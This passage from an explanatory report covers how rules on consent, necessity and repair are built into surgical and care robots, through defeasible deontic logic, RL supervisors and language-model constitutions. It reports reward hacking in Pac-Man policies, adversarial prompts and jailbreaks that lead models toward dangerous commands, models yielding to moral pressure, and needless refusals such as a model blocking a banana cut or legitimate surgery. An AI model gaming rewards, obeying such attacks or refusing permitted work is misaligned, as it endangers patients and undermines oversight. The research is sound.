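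That is the right result for blame, but it leaves the patient with an open wound that no rule requires anyone to close. The duty to close a lawful incision needs its own rule:

Closure: open surgical wound ⇒O make it safe

"Make it safe" is better than "stitch it", because surgeons sometimes leave a contaminated wound open on purpose under a dressing.

Injuries justified by necessity need a further rule about what is owed afterward. Van der Torre and Tan distinguish duties that an exception cancels completely from *prima facie* duties, which still count when a stronger reason outweighs them. If you break a promise to prevent a disaster, for example, the promise still counts. As in the burning house, necessity outweighs a ban without cancelling it, which may help explain the shipowner's duty to pay in *Vincent*. A robot that dislocates a pedestrian's shoulder in a justified rescue should therefore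 have a separate duty to get her treated and report the injury.

The wording of the chain also matters. Under "¬injure ⊗ treat ⊗ report", the robot would have to report an injury only if it had failed to treat it. Combining "treat and report" in one item avoids this, but then an injured person who refused treatment would also cancel the duty to report. Two chains are safer, one ending in treatment and the other in a report, with Consent and Necessity ranked above both.

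Missing records cause another problem, because under the proof conditions the robot counts as having broken a duty unless the facts show that it fulfilled it. If its log does not show whether it injured someone, the robot acquires a duty to treat and report. This default is cautious, but a street robot would have to record every passer-by as uninjured or report them all. Its designer could instead require positive evidence of an injury before the duty arises.

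The greatest drawback of ⊗ is that it makes a repaired violation count as compliance. In an example from Governatori and colleagues, a customer must pay an invoice within seven days, or else pay 5% interest, or else 10%. A customer who eventually pays the 10% has still complied with the contract. That suits invoices, but a hospital could claim perfect compliance for a robot that regularly injured patients and then treated them. The alternative is to write the repair as a separate rule:

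O(¬injure), injure ⇒O treat and report

The robot then owes the same treatment and report, but it has broken the Ban even if it provides both. Separate rules are better for injuries because the number of violations matters as much as the number of repairs.

### Consent withdrawn with the patient open

A robot is repairing a woman's hernia under local anaesthetic. It has cut through her skin and muscle when she tells the surgeon to stop, calmly and with full capacity. Finishing the repair means more cutting, closing the wound means pushing a needle through her skin, and leaving it open risks bleeding and infection. Every option injures her or lets her come to harm. The law does not settle how far a surgeon may continue in such a case.

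Unless the rules include times, the Ban now makes the lawful incision a violation. The patient no longer consents, so the robot can prove a duty not to injure her, and the facts include an injury. The repair rule therefore applies, as if the robot had cut her without permission. Times could not solve Forrester's paradox, but they are essential here because the program has to check each injury against the consent that existed when the robot caused it.

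The Ban also conflicts with Closure, because stitching is an injury. If nobody ranks the two rules, the robot cannot prove either that it must close the wound or that it must not. Closure should outrank the Ban, but only for what is needed to make the wound safe.

In the four-rule version, a refusal forbids the robot to cut and outranks every permission, so her "stop" would also forbid the stitches. The rules need to treat continuing the repair and closing the wound as separate acts. "Stop" should forbid the repair but not count as refusing closure unless she makes that clear, since hardly anyone who stops an operation wants to be left with an open wound.

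| Time | What the robot does | Status of the injury | What the robot owes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Opens the skin with her consent | Exception | To make the wound safe later, under Closure |
| 10:20 | Cuts for five more seconds after she says stop | Violation, unless the cut was needed to make her safe | To treat and report |
| 10:22 | Stitches the wound | Exception | To use no more force than closing requires |

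The duty to close the wound is not a contrary-to-duty obligation, because the incision was lawful when the robot made it and the patient broke no duty by changing her mind. A contrary-to-duty obligation arises only from the extra five seconds of cutting, which did violate a duty.

The ranking approach also favours closing the wound, because that is the best outcome still available. Carmo and Jones's axioms can lead to a much worse answer. Suppose a programmer assumes that finishing with the patient's consent is better than closing early, and that finishing against her will is better than leaving her to bleed. By the same argument as for the bruise and the broken arm, the axioms then imply that once she withdraws her consent, the robot has a duty to finish the operation against her will, even though it could close the wound.

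She might also refuse the stitches. Since Refusal outranks Necessity, letting Closure outrank Refusal would be inconsistent. But the robot may not be able to tell a settled refusal from panic, and a mistake either way could be serious. If it has already clamped the bleeding vessels, it can keep the clamps closed without cutting or piercing anything new while the surgeon finds out what she wants.

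If the patient is sedated, it may be unclear whether she has the capacity to withdraw consent, and therefore whether any further cutting is a violation. Under the principle proposed by van der Torre and Tan, the log would record that cutting as a violation until someone established an exception. This is safer than assuming an exception, because it gives the hospital a reason to investigate.

A surgeon can avoid some of these conflicts by asking the patient beforehand what she would want if she stopped the operation halfway. If she agrees in advance to be stitched up, Consent covers the stitches. She can still change her mind, but she would have to refuse the stitches as well as the repair.

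## Putting the logic in control of a robot

Rules about consent, necessity and repair protect a patient only if a robot's software applies them before the robot moves. Researchers have worked on this for two decades, starting with written hospital scenarios and moving on to game characters that learn by trial and error. In 2026 they tried a simulated robot arm that has to find the relevant facts in a camera image.

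### A theorem prover in intensive care

*Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots* (Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello, 2006) proposes that a robot should act only if a theorem prover, a program that searches for proofs, can prove the action permissible under an ethical code that people have chosen. Its example is an intensive care unit with two robots. One looks after a patient on life support and could switch off the life support to obtain organs for five people on waiting lists. The other looks after a patient in extreme pain and could delay an expensive painkiller to save the hospital money.

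| Code | Duty of the life-support robot | Duty of the painkiller robot |
|---|---|---|
| J | Switch it off | None |
| J* | Switch it off | Delay the drug |
| O | None | Do not delay the drug |
| O* | Keep it on | Do not delay the drug |

The prover takes each code in turn and looks for a proof that both patients will receive proper care. It finds one only for O*. Code O contains nothing objectionable, but it does not address life support and so guarantees nothing about it.

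If the prover cannot settle whether an action is permissible, the robot suspends the action while people work out the answer. This is much like requiring a strong permission. Waiting suits a robot about to switch off a ventilator, but a bleeding patient could die in the meantime. Bringsjord and colleagues acknowledged that their method did not handle duties that somebody had already broken, and they used Chisholm's paradox to show how hard it would be to add this.

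In a 2009 report, the roboticist Ronald Arkin and his colleagues at Georgia Tech described an *ethical governor* they had designed for armed robots. It sits between the weapon and the software that proposes a shot. The weapon fires only if the laws of war do not prohibit the shot and at least one rule of engagement requires it. Arkin later adapted the idea to a robot that intervenes when a conversation between a person with Parkinson's disease and their carer goes badly.

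### Supervising a learned policy

Many robots now learn their behaviour. In *reinforcement learning*, software tries actions, receives numerical rewards and gradually forms a *policy*, which selects an action for each situation. A policy that maximises reward will break a rule whenever doing so earns more reward.

*Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2022) adds a *normative supervisor* to a reinforcement-learning policy. Before each move, the supervisor translates the current situation into facts, runs a prover for defeasible deontic logic and removes the actions that break a rule. The policy then picks the best remaining action. If every action breaks a rule, the supervisor allows those with the highest score, which is roughly the number of rules in an action's favour minus the number against it. This score would be a poor guide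 for injuries, because a bruise and a fracture might each count as one broken rule.

The researchers tested the supervisor on Pac-Man, a game in which a character eats pellets in a maze with two ghosts. The character can sometimes eat the ghosts for extra points, but they banned this. Without the supervisor, the policy ate about 1.7 ghosts per game. With it, the figure fell to 0.04, and the policy still won about 91% of its games. The prover took about a millisecond to reach each verdict.

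Most of the remaining violations happened when Pac-Man was trapped between two ghosts and every move risked eating one. A filter that checks one move at a time cannot prevent this, because each move into the trap was legal. The researchers tried declaring parts of the maze off limits. When they closed whole regions around the pellets that make ghosts edible, Pac-Man could not reach all its food and never won. It won 13.9% of games when they closed only the cells holding those pellets. One reason it did not win more often was that the policy kept recommending moves the supervisor blocked, and its next choice was sometimes to stand still.

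In another version, Pac-Man could eat ghosts freely once it had broken the ban. It ate 97 ghosts in 1,000 games of this version, compared with 43 under the plain ban. Neufeld and colleagues explain that the policy learned to enter situations where eating a ghost was unavoidable because it could earn extra points after a violation. A care robot rewarded for completed washes could similarly learn to leave a resident unwashed until a sore made it permissible to hold his arm.

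A programmer can penalise an action during training instead of blocking it. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) uses the prover to decide when to penalise the learning software. *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) attaches a penalty to each kind of violation and gives no reward for compliance. If compliance were rewarded, the software could collect more reward by prolonging its task, because it also complies with a rule when the rule does not apply.

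The penalties have to be the right size. In *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan calculate the right size from a ranking of the rules. They prove that the resulting policy minimises violations of the top rule, then of the next rule as far as the top one allows. For two rules on a small map, the calculation took about two and a half hours and up to 256 gigabytes of memory.

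A strict ranking can also stop a robot from acting at all. If avoiding collisions comes first, a driverless car should never leave the garage, because every journey carries some risk. Likewise, a surgical robot that ranked avoiding injury above everything else would never operate. In *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026) therefore search for penalties that let a large improvement on a minor rule outweigh a slight worsening on a major one.

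Their policies use neural networks, which can handle far more situations than the earlier tables of values. Under the ban on eating ghosts, violations fell from about 3.6 per game to less than 0.01. The team then added a more important duty to eat a ghost early in the game, which conflicts with the ban much as a duty to operate conflicts with a ban on cutting. With the learning algorithm PPO, Pac-Man failed this duty in under 4% of games and ate about one ghost per game, which is all the duty requires. With another algorithm, DQN, Pac-Man failed it in 41% of games and won only 18%. The researchers also added a contrary-to-duty obligation, which required Pac-Man to stand still for a turn after eating a ghost. With PPO, Pac-Man broke that rule about three times per 1,000 games.

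Penalties are much less effective when the software has to infer the rule. In *NormGym* (2026), the rule was hidden from the learning software. In one test, adding penalties cut the share of runs that completed the task from 100% to 10.7%, while the share that completed it and obeyed the rule rose only from 6.7% to 8.0%. Frequent waiting may explain the drop in completed runs. The penalties covered both collisions and rule violations, so the test does not isolate the effect of penalizing violations.

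For injuries, blocking actions and penalizing them work best together. Penalties can teach a policy to avoid traps but only make violations rarer, while a filter can block a particular cut and apply a new rule without retraining. *Normative Narrator* (Neufeld and van Berkel, 2026) describes a supervisor that can do both and explains why it allowed one action and not the others. The paper demonstrates it on a simulated taxi with special rules for emergencies. Such an explanation would help a patient's family challenge a robot's decision.

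Pac-Man's supervisor receives the exact position of every ghost. Neufeld and colleagues point out that in more complex settings, the supervisor's reasoning would be only as accurate as the robot's perception.

### From a camera image to a blocked push

Waldner and colleagues used their simulated arm and its nine-cell grid to measure how much perception matters. The arm has to push a 9 cm wide cube to the cell opposite its starting point, and each cell is about 13 cm wide. The planning software receives a camera image and the positions of the arm's joints, but not the position of the cube.

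The cube is banned from the centre cell until the sign turns green. While the sign is yellow, the arm must push the cube into a check-in cell. If the cube has stayed out of the centre until then, the sign turns green. Otherwise the sign turns red and the arm must stop moving. If the cube is in the centre without permission, the arm has a repair duty to push it out.

Suppose the sign is yellow and the planner is considering a push that would leave the cube in the centre.

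1. The camera supplies an image of 224 × 224 pixels, and a neural network compresses it into a list of numbers.
2. A *world model*, which has learned how pushes change the scene, predicts what that list would be after the push.
3. A *probe*, software trained to read one property from the list, converts the prediction into coordinates for the cube. Another probe reads the colour of the sign.
4. The coordinates fall inside the centre cell, so the software records the fact "the cube is in cell 4".
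5. The logic finds that the ban applies and that no green sign defeats it. The verdict is that the push is illegal.
6. The planner deletes the push from its tree of possible plans, which extend up to three pushes ahead. It carries out the first push of a plan that remains, then takes a new image and starts again.

The logic takes about 17 milliseconds per decision, while the planner takes 12.5 seconds for each push it carries out, so the speed of the logic is not the obstacle, at least with a dozen rules.

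### Obeying the law with imperfect eyesight

The researchers tested each version of the planner in 400 episodes, with 50 variations on each of eight pairs of starting and finishing cells. An episode counted as lawful only if no part of the cube entered an illegal cell.

| Planner | Treatment of an illegal push | Lawful episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Law-ignoring | Disregards the verdict | About 11% |
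| Law-pricing | Allows it if it brings the cube more than 6.7 cm closer to the goal | About 45% |
| Law-following | Deletes it | 64.7% |
| Law-following, with a 4 cm safety margin | Deletes it, treating the cube as larger than it is | 88.7% |
| Law-following, with perfect perception | Deletes it | 93% |

The law-following planner reached its goal in only 66.2% of episodes, largely because breaking the law turned the sign red and stopped the arm. The law-ignoring planner almost always reached its goal.

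With perfect perception, the same rules and planner produced lawful episodes 93% of the time, so most of the failures came from *grounding errors*, in which the robot misperceives the world and applies the rules to false information. The predicted position of the cube was off by an average of 3.1 cm, a large error because a 9 cm cube centered in a 13.3 cm cell has only about 2 cm to spare on each side.

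The safety margin works like the margin around a surgical robot's no-go region. It made the planner more lawful and more successful, because the arm had to stop less often. But one prediction in a hundred was wrong by 19 cm or more. A 19 cm margin would completely cover the neighbouring cells and leave the arm no lawful route past the centre.

Grounding errors also created duties that did not apply. The repair duty arose 129 times for the law-following planner, but in 68 of those cases the cube was not in the centre. The logic in those 68 cases was correct given the false fact. A compliance score does not count this as a failure, so the researchers found it only by comparing the software's log of facts, rules and verdicts with the true positions.

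In a further test, Waldner and colleagues changed the law during the task. A new rule required the cube to return to its starting cell, and the sign no longer permitted entry to the centre. In 152 of the 400 episodes, the cube was in the centre when the law changed, and in 112 of these it had been there with permission. Under the repair duty, it left the centre by the next step in 114 of the 152 episodes.

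A patient who withdraws consent during an operation puts a surgical robot in a similar position. The arm's rules treated a cube that had entered lawfully the same as one that had not. This did no damage because the arm can easily push a cube out of a cell, but an instrument inside a patient may need to come out more slowly and carefully.

### One ban, four readings

Even with perfect perception, somebody has to decide what "the cube must not enter the centre cell" means. The rule could refer to the cube's middle point or to any part of the cube, and it could apply throughout each push or only when the cube comes to rest. All four combinations are faithful to the rule. Waldner and colleagues scored the episodes they had already run on this one ban under each reading.

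| Reading of the ban | Law-ignoring | Law-pricing | Law-following |
|---|---|---|---|
| No part of the cube may enter at any time | 11.3% | 44.8% | 65.5% |
| No part may be inside when the cube is at rest | 13.0% | 49.7% | 83.3% |
| The middle point may not enter at any time | 13.8% | 55.7% | 94.8% |
| The middle point may not be inside when the cube is at rest | 35.2% | 68.0% | 97.8% |

The law-following planner's score rises from 65.5% to 97.8% although the arm did the same things, a larger increase than the gain from perfect perception. The researchers did not rerun the episodes, so the table does not show how the arm would have behaved if its planner had followed another reading.

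A manufacturer could use this freedom to report a better safety record without improving its robot. Waldner and colleagues recommend publishing each rule together with the physical test its drafters had in mind. They add that legislators would be unlikely to notice the alternatives, which emerged only when engineers built the system.

### From cubes to people

The experiment involved no people, so anything it suggests about injury is an inference. Both problems would probably be worse in a hospital or care home.

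It is easy to train a probe to read a cube's position, because the simulator records the true position and researchers can measure the probe's error against it. Nobody has a comparable record of whether a patient understands an operation or feels pressure from her family. Pain is a little easier, because people can report it, but a probe trained on those reports would be least reliable for people who cannot speak or who have no feeling in their legs.

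A justification depends on several facts at once. Suppose a robot judges separately whether a patient has capacity, is adequately informed, is free from pressure, has agreed to this particular act and has not changed her mind. If each judgement is right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, all five are right only about 77% of the time (0.95⁵).

Safety margins are harder to design for facts such as consent. The arm can stay 4 cm further from the centre, but consent has no equivalent distance. A designer could require stronger evidence before the robot treats a patient as having consented. That protects her from an unwanted cut, but waiting for the evidence could harm her if she did consent and the surgery is urgent.

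False repair duties would also matter more. An arm that moves a cube unnecessarily wastes a few seconds, but a robot that wrongly concludes it has injured someone might hold her down to treat a wound she does not have. It would be safer to let the robot stop and call for help on weak evidence, but require a person's confirmation before it touches her again.

"Do not injure" also has several possible physical meanings. An engineer might test for excessive force, damaged tissue or reported pain, and these tests can give different results.

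| Event | Force above a set limit? | Tissue damage? | Reported pain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest compressions that break nothing, on an unconscious patient | Yes | No | No |
| An electrosurgical cut under anaesthetic | No | Yes | No |
| A painful but harmless knee stretch | No | No | Yes |
| A light hold on a man who objects | No | No | No |

If injury means damage or pain, force is only a proxy for it. The timing of the check can also change the result, because a bruise may not appear until hours after a robot has logged a wash as free of injuries. A regulator comparing two care robots would need to know which test each manufacturer used and when it checked for injuries.

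### What a fixed force limit can and cannot do

A fixed force limit avoids most of these difficulties. The controller stops the robot if a sensor reading exceeds the limit. This decision does not depend on facts about consent, capacity or best interests, so mistakes about them cannot affect it. Engineers can also test the limit by pressing the robot against a measuring instrument, without judging a patient's state of mind.

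For the same reason, a robot cannot use a force limit to identify a justified injury, such as a rib broken during CPR. Nor can it use one to identify a wrong that requires little force, such as an unauthorised electrosurgical cut or the light hold on a man who objects.

A designer could combine the two methods by using the logic to forbid some contact even below the force limit, but never to raise the limit. Only a person could raise it, for a named act such as CPR, and the original limit would return afterwards. If the robot had wrong information about consent, it could still touch or cut someone against their will, but the error could not raise the force limit.

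## Rules in plain language for robots run by language models

The logical rules work only after somebody has turned words such as "consent" into symbols that a computer can test. Pierre Sermanet and colleagues at Google DeepMind write in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* that roboticists in 2009 thought nobody could build Asimov's laws into a machine because the laws are in English: "how the heck do you program that?" Language models have largely removed that obstacle. An engineer can now give a robot a *constitution*, which is a list of rules in plain sentences, and the model applies them.

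### How a constitution works

In the simplest design, the engineer pastes the whole constitution into the model's prompt, the text the model processes before it answers. The prompt also contains an image from the robot's camera, a short description of the situation, the robot's instruction, and the question of whether that instruction directly violates the constitution. The model answers true or false, gives a reason, cites a rule and suggests a safer instruction. In one example, the instruction was for a robot chef to leave the kitchen with the stove on. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro flagged a violation, cited a rule about fire hazards and suggested turning off the stove first.

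Some developers use a constitution in training instead. *Claude's Constitution* describes the values and behaviour Anthropic wants from its Claude models, and Anthropic uses it to help train them. A hospital could edit a constitution in a prompt within minutes, but usually only the developer can retrain a model on a new one.

A second model can also use the constitution to check the first. Sermanet and colleagues tried this on seven driving situations in which an attacker had tricked a model into giving a dangerous command, such as driving into a pedestrian. Gemini caught five of the seven with no constitution or other help, and all seven with an amended constitution of 24 rules. But every command in the test was dangerous, so a model that rejected everything would also have caught all seven.

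### The ASIMOV benchmark

The researchers built a benchmark called ASIMOV to measure how often a model's verdicts match people's. Some of its questions start with ordinary photographs of homes and offices. An AI model proposes a dangerous addition, such as a chainsaw on a dining table. An image generator then adds it, and the first model writes instructions for the new picture. Cutting off a table leg with the chainsaw is desirable for a demolition robot but not for a robot butler. Other questions start with injury reports from about 100 American hospitals, and the rest are dilemmas, many based on science fiction.

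The collection contains almost three million instructions, but the scores are based on a much smaller set with 1,140 human labels. People marked each instruction as desirable or undesirable, which is not the same as justified or unjustified. For example, pouring boiling liquid into a bin is undesirable even if it injures nobody.

The researchers also used AI to write constitutions. Gemini generated rules from the altered pictures, and software merged them into lists while leaving out duplicates. An amending loop then revised each rule:

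1. A language model invents a situation in which following the rule would lead to a bad result.
2. The model rewrites the rule to deal with that situation.
3. The loop repeats until the model finds no further counterexample, or until it reaches a set number of rounds.

Sermanet and colleagues illustrate the loop with a life-saving operation, which Asimov's First Law forbids. The amendment requires the robot to minimise harm, which may let it operate. The example was a thought experiment, and no model in the study had to decide whether to cut a patient.

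### What amending did to the scores

The team scored each constitution twice. In the normal test, the model applied the constitution. In the adversarial test, the team prompted the model to treat good as bad and bad as good, but still to follow the constitution strictly. A high score on the adversarial test means the rules contain enough information to guide even a model with bad values.

| Constitution | Normal | Adversarial | Average |
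|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Asimov's laws, amended twice | 83.0% | 60.9% | 71.9% |
| Asimov's laws, amended ten times | 81.5% | 54.0% | 67.7% |
| 32 rules generated from images | 79.1% | 58.4% | 68.7% |
| The same 32 rules, amended five times | 86.7% | 74.6% | 80.6% |
| 128 rules generated from images, amended ten times | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

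The best average, 84.3%, overstates how useful constitutions were in ordinary conditions. In the normal test, the best constitution in the table scored only about four points higher than having none, and the 32 unamended rules scored lower than having none. The model without a constitution was also at a disadvantage because it was asked a vaguer question, whether the instruction was desirable. The researchers compared 339 constitutions on the same questions, so part of the best one's lead was probably luck.

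Amending raised the score of the 32 generated rules from 68.7% to 80.6%, but it lowered the score of Asimov's laws no matter how many rounds the researchers ran. Most of the loss came in the adversarial test, probably because a model can apply "do not injure" without deciding what is good, but has to weigh outcomes to "minimise harm", and the adversarial prompt had reversed the values it would use to weigh them. The benchmark also consists largely of careless or reckless acts, for which a flat ban on injury usually gives the right answer, so a sensible exception has few chances to improve the score.

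### The amended rules on the running cases

The table below compares the amended First Law with the rule "obtain consent before performing any actions", from one of the generated constitutions. The comparison is based on the literal wording of both rules, but a model might interpret them more sensibly.

| Case | Minimise harm | Obtain consent first | English law |
|---|---|---|---|
| A patient agrees to an operation she needs | Permits | Permits | Permits |
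| A patient with capacity refuses a life-saving operation | Permits | Forbids | Forbids |
| An unconscious patient needs urgent surgery | Permits | Forbids | Permits, unless she validly refused it beforehand |
| A van is about to hit a pedestrian | Permits pulling her away | Forbids | Permits |
| A man who lacks capacity fights the cleaning of an infected sore | Permits a hold | Forbids | Permits a brief, proportionate hold |
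| An unwilling patient's organs would save five others | Permits | Forbids | Forbids |

"Minimise harm" is a short form of Lin's net-harm test and has the same weakness with refusals. It is also worse than Lin's test because it doesn't specify whose harm counts, so it permits the organ harvest.

The consent rule protects a patient who refuses treatment, but it would also leave an unconscious patient to die. It is too broad as well, since a robot would need consent to pick up a cup. The same constitution also tells the robot always to put human safety and well-being first, but it doesn't rank the two rules, so the model has to choose between them when a patient is unconscious. A language model will usually produce an answer despite the conflict. In defeasible logic, an unresolved conflict like this would produce no conclusion, and a programmer could find the missing priority.

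A constitution could also state the ranking in English. It could forbid the robot to cut anyone without valid consent, except in an emergency when the patient lacks capacity and the operation is in her best interests. The exception would not apply if she had refused the operation while she had capacity. This is roughly the content of the four surgical rules.

The amending loop might reach the same wording if it generated the right counterexamples, first a patient who refuses and then one who refuses while confused. But the loop can stop because the model fails to produce another counterexample, even if the rule still has exceptions. It also has no step for checking amendments against the law. Sermanet and colleagues want people to review every constitution before use, but the winning one is about 298,000 characters long, the length of a short novel, so reviewing it would be a large job.

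### Newer benchmarks and robots

Google has since trained a robot model on ASIMOV questions (*Gemini Robotics*, 2025). *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) introduced a second version of the benchmark, ASIMOV-2.0. It tests whether models can estimate how severe an injury would be, spot danger in a video and respect the limits of a particular robot body, such as a maximum load of 10 kg per arm. The severity questions are a step towards judging whether an injury is proportionate, as necessity requires.

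Google uses several layers of protection. According to *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), the model reasons about safety before acting, and separate low-level systems handle dangers such as collisions. In July 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) reported that a newer model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, was significantly better at following safety instructions, but its model card restricts use in healthcare. In November, the company released a benchmark for attempts to trick robots into unsafe behaviour. Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5% of them, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026).

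A model can also judge a written scenario correctly and still fail when it controls a robot. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday situations. The models were nearly always safe in text, but when they controlled a simulated robot in the same situations, they often misunderstood their surroundings. Haiku 5.5, one of the smaller models, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the situations to expose failures, so these rates do not predict how often such things would happen in a home. The results still show that a good score on written questions, like those in much of the first ASIMOV benchmark, is weak evidence of safe behaviour.

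Refusals are unreliable too. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) describes RoboHarm, a benchmark in which three AI models controlled real pairs of robot arms. Researchers gave the models five deliberately hazardous tasks and recorded only 22 explicit refusals in 300 trials, 20 of them from one model on one task.

Cui, Zhao and colleagues argue in *EmbodiSafety* (2026) that rule-following tests and yes-or-no verdicts do not adequately show whether a model understands a hazard and can choose a safe action. Their benchmark has 1,092 tasks based on a single moment and 540 that unfold over a longer period. The longer tasks suit care better, because whether it is acceptable to wash someone can change within ten minutes.

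### Can models recognise a justified injury?

There is little direct evidence on whether a model would allow a cut that a patient has agreed to and forbid the same cut if she refuses. None of these benchmarks focuses on that question, but the available results suggest that models can make mistakes in both directions.

In a live demonstration by Sermanet and colleagues, a model watched a video call and judged whether instructions broke its constitution. It correctly objected to using a knife on a person's hand, citing a rule against harming living things. In another session it needlessly refused to let someone cut a banana, because it classed the banana as fragile and its constitution protected fragile items. Read literally, the rule against harming living things would also stop a surgeon from operating on a hand.

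A model may refuse legitimate surgery because of its safety training, as the trolley experiments suggested. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* suggests that the models may also have learned from human culture that personal force matters morally, which could lead them to refuse surgery because it involves a good deal of such force.

Research on consent has mostly examined conversation. *Measuring Moral LLM Responses in Multilingual Capacities* (2025) scores how well models' answers respect other people's choices, using questions such as how a character could pressure a spouse into an open marriage. Such questions can show whether a model will help someone override another person's choice, but not whether it accounts for the fact that a patient's agreement can make an injury permissible.

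Models may also abandon a correct judgement under pressure. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) measured how nine models changed their answers when someone pushed them towards a right or a wrong one. On factual questions, they followed good pushes about 1.6 times as readily as bad ones. On moral questions they hardly distinguished the two, with a ratio of 1.04. Longer reasoning made this worse for GPT-4o, an older model, which gave in to harmful pushes from a supposed moral authority 56% of the time, compared with 10% in the baseline condition. A surgical robot with this weakness might respect a patient's refusal until a senior doctor told it that operating was right.

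A useful test would present the same incision several times, changing only whether the patient agrees, refuses, withdraws her agreement, or is unconscious. It would also have to report wrongful injuries and needless refusals separately. Otherwise, on a benchmark of 95 reckless acts and five justified injuries, a model that forbids every injury would score 95% despite being useless in an operating theatre.

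### Translating law into logic

Language models can also help write formal rules. This would save a lot of work, because an experienced coder can turn only four or five pages of law into logic per day. In *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*, Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025) tested this on the complaint-handling provisions of an Australian telecommunications code, comparing the models' rules with 52 rules written by experts.

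| Model | Rules written | Rules that fully matched an expert's | Share of the experts' rules covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, all provisions at once | 36 | 29 (81%) | 56% |
| GPT-4o, after extra training on similar provisions | 45 | 36 (80%) | 69% |
| o3, one provision at a time | 57 | 36 (63%) | 69% |

Even the best results missed 16 of the 52 expert rules. The models in this comparison always labelled obligations, permissions and prohibitions correctly, but had more trouble with the conditions attached to them. These models are now old, and newer ones may do better, but the older models' typical errors show what a reviewer should look for.

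| Error in the telecommunications rules | The same error in surgical rules |
|---|---|
| Listed the exceptions that let a company close a complaint, but left out the ban on closing it | Consent permits cutting, but nothing forbids cutting without it |
| Joined conditions with "and" where the law has "or" | Surgery requires both consent and an emergency |
| Made it a duty to close a complaint once the customer consents (an early version of the prompt) | Consent creates a duty to operate |
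| Used a name for a condition that no other rule uses | One rule establishes "patient agreed", another waits for "valid consent", and the permission never applies |

The scoring counted some correct answers as errors. Each expert rule could match only one of a model's rules, so a model lost marks if it correctly split a provision into several rules. Models also lost marks for including a legal duty that the experts had left out.

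Human experts also often disagree about the right answer. Horner and colleagues describe an experiment in which three experienced coders translated the same part of Australia's Copyright Act. When they worked independently, only about 3% of their rules had the same meaning. After they agreed on a common vocabulary, the figure rose to between 26% and 53%. A model whose reading matches one expert's may therefore still differ from another's, and only a court can settle which reading is right.

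*Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (2026) proposes translating traffic rules into code in stages, which makes some of these choices visible. The model identifies who is doing what and under what conditions, describes the implied situation in plain words, maps it to logical terms and then writes the code. A lawyer who can't read the code could still check the plain description. For a rule that patients may refuse treatment, the lawyer could see whether the description extends that right to life-saving treatment.

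### Plain language or formal rules?

Plain language covers more situations than formal rules do. A language model that has never been given a rule about chainsaws on dining tables can still recognise the danger, while a formal system can use only the facts that somebody has defined. In the earlier example of the patient who withdrew her consent, the four rules failed because none of them mentioned withdrawal. A language model that read the nurse's note would probably have understood it.

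Formal rules are more predictable than rules in plain language. They give the same verdict every time on the same facts, and a designer can work out beforehand what a change will do. Horner and colleagues found that their models' outputs varied between runs even with settings meant to prevent this. The effects of changing plain-language rules are also harder to predict. The scores for Asimov's laws dropped even though each amendment looked like an improvement when the model wrote it.

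A patient's family can read a constitution without learning any logic, but to audit the robot they also need to know why it acted as it did. In one driving example, the model cited ten rules for a single verdict, and its written explanation may not reflect how it reached that verdict. A proof in defeasible logic shows which rule overrode the others and which facts the proof relied on. Those facts can still be wrong, but the family would know which ones to challenge.

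A designer can assign the language model and the formal rules to the tasks where their mistakes are less dangerous. The model could stop the robot when it detects a problem that nobody foresaw, but only a formal rule, applied to facts that a responsible person has confirmed, could permit an injury. A mistake by the model could therefore cause a needless delay but could not authorise a cut. A delay could still be fatal for an unconscious patient, so a surgeon would need a quick way to override the stop.
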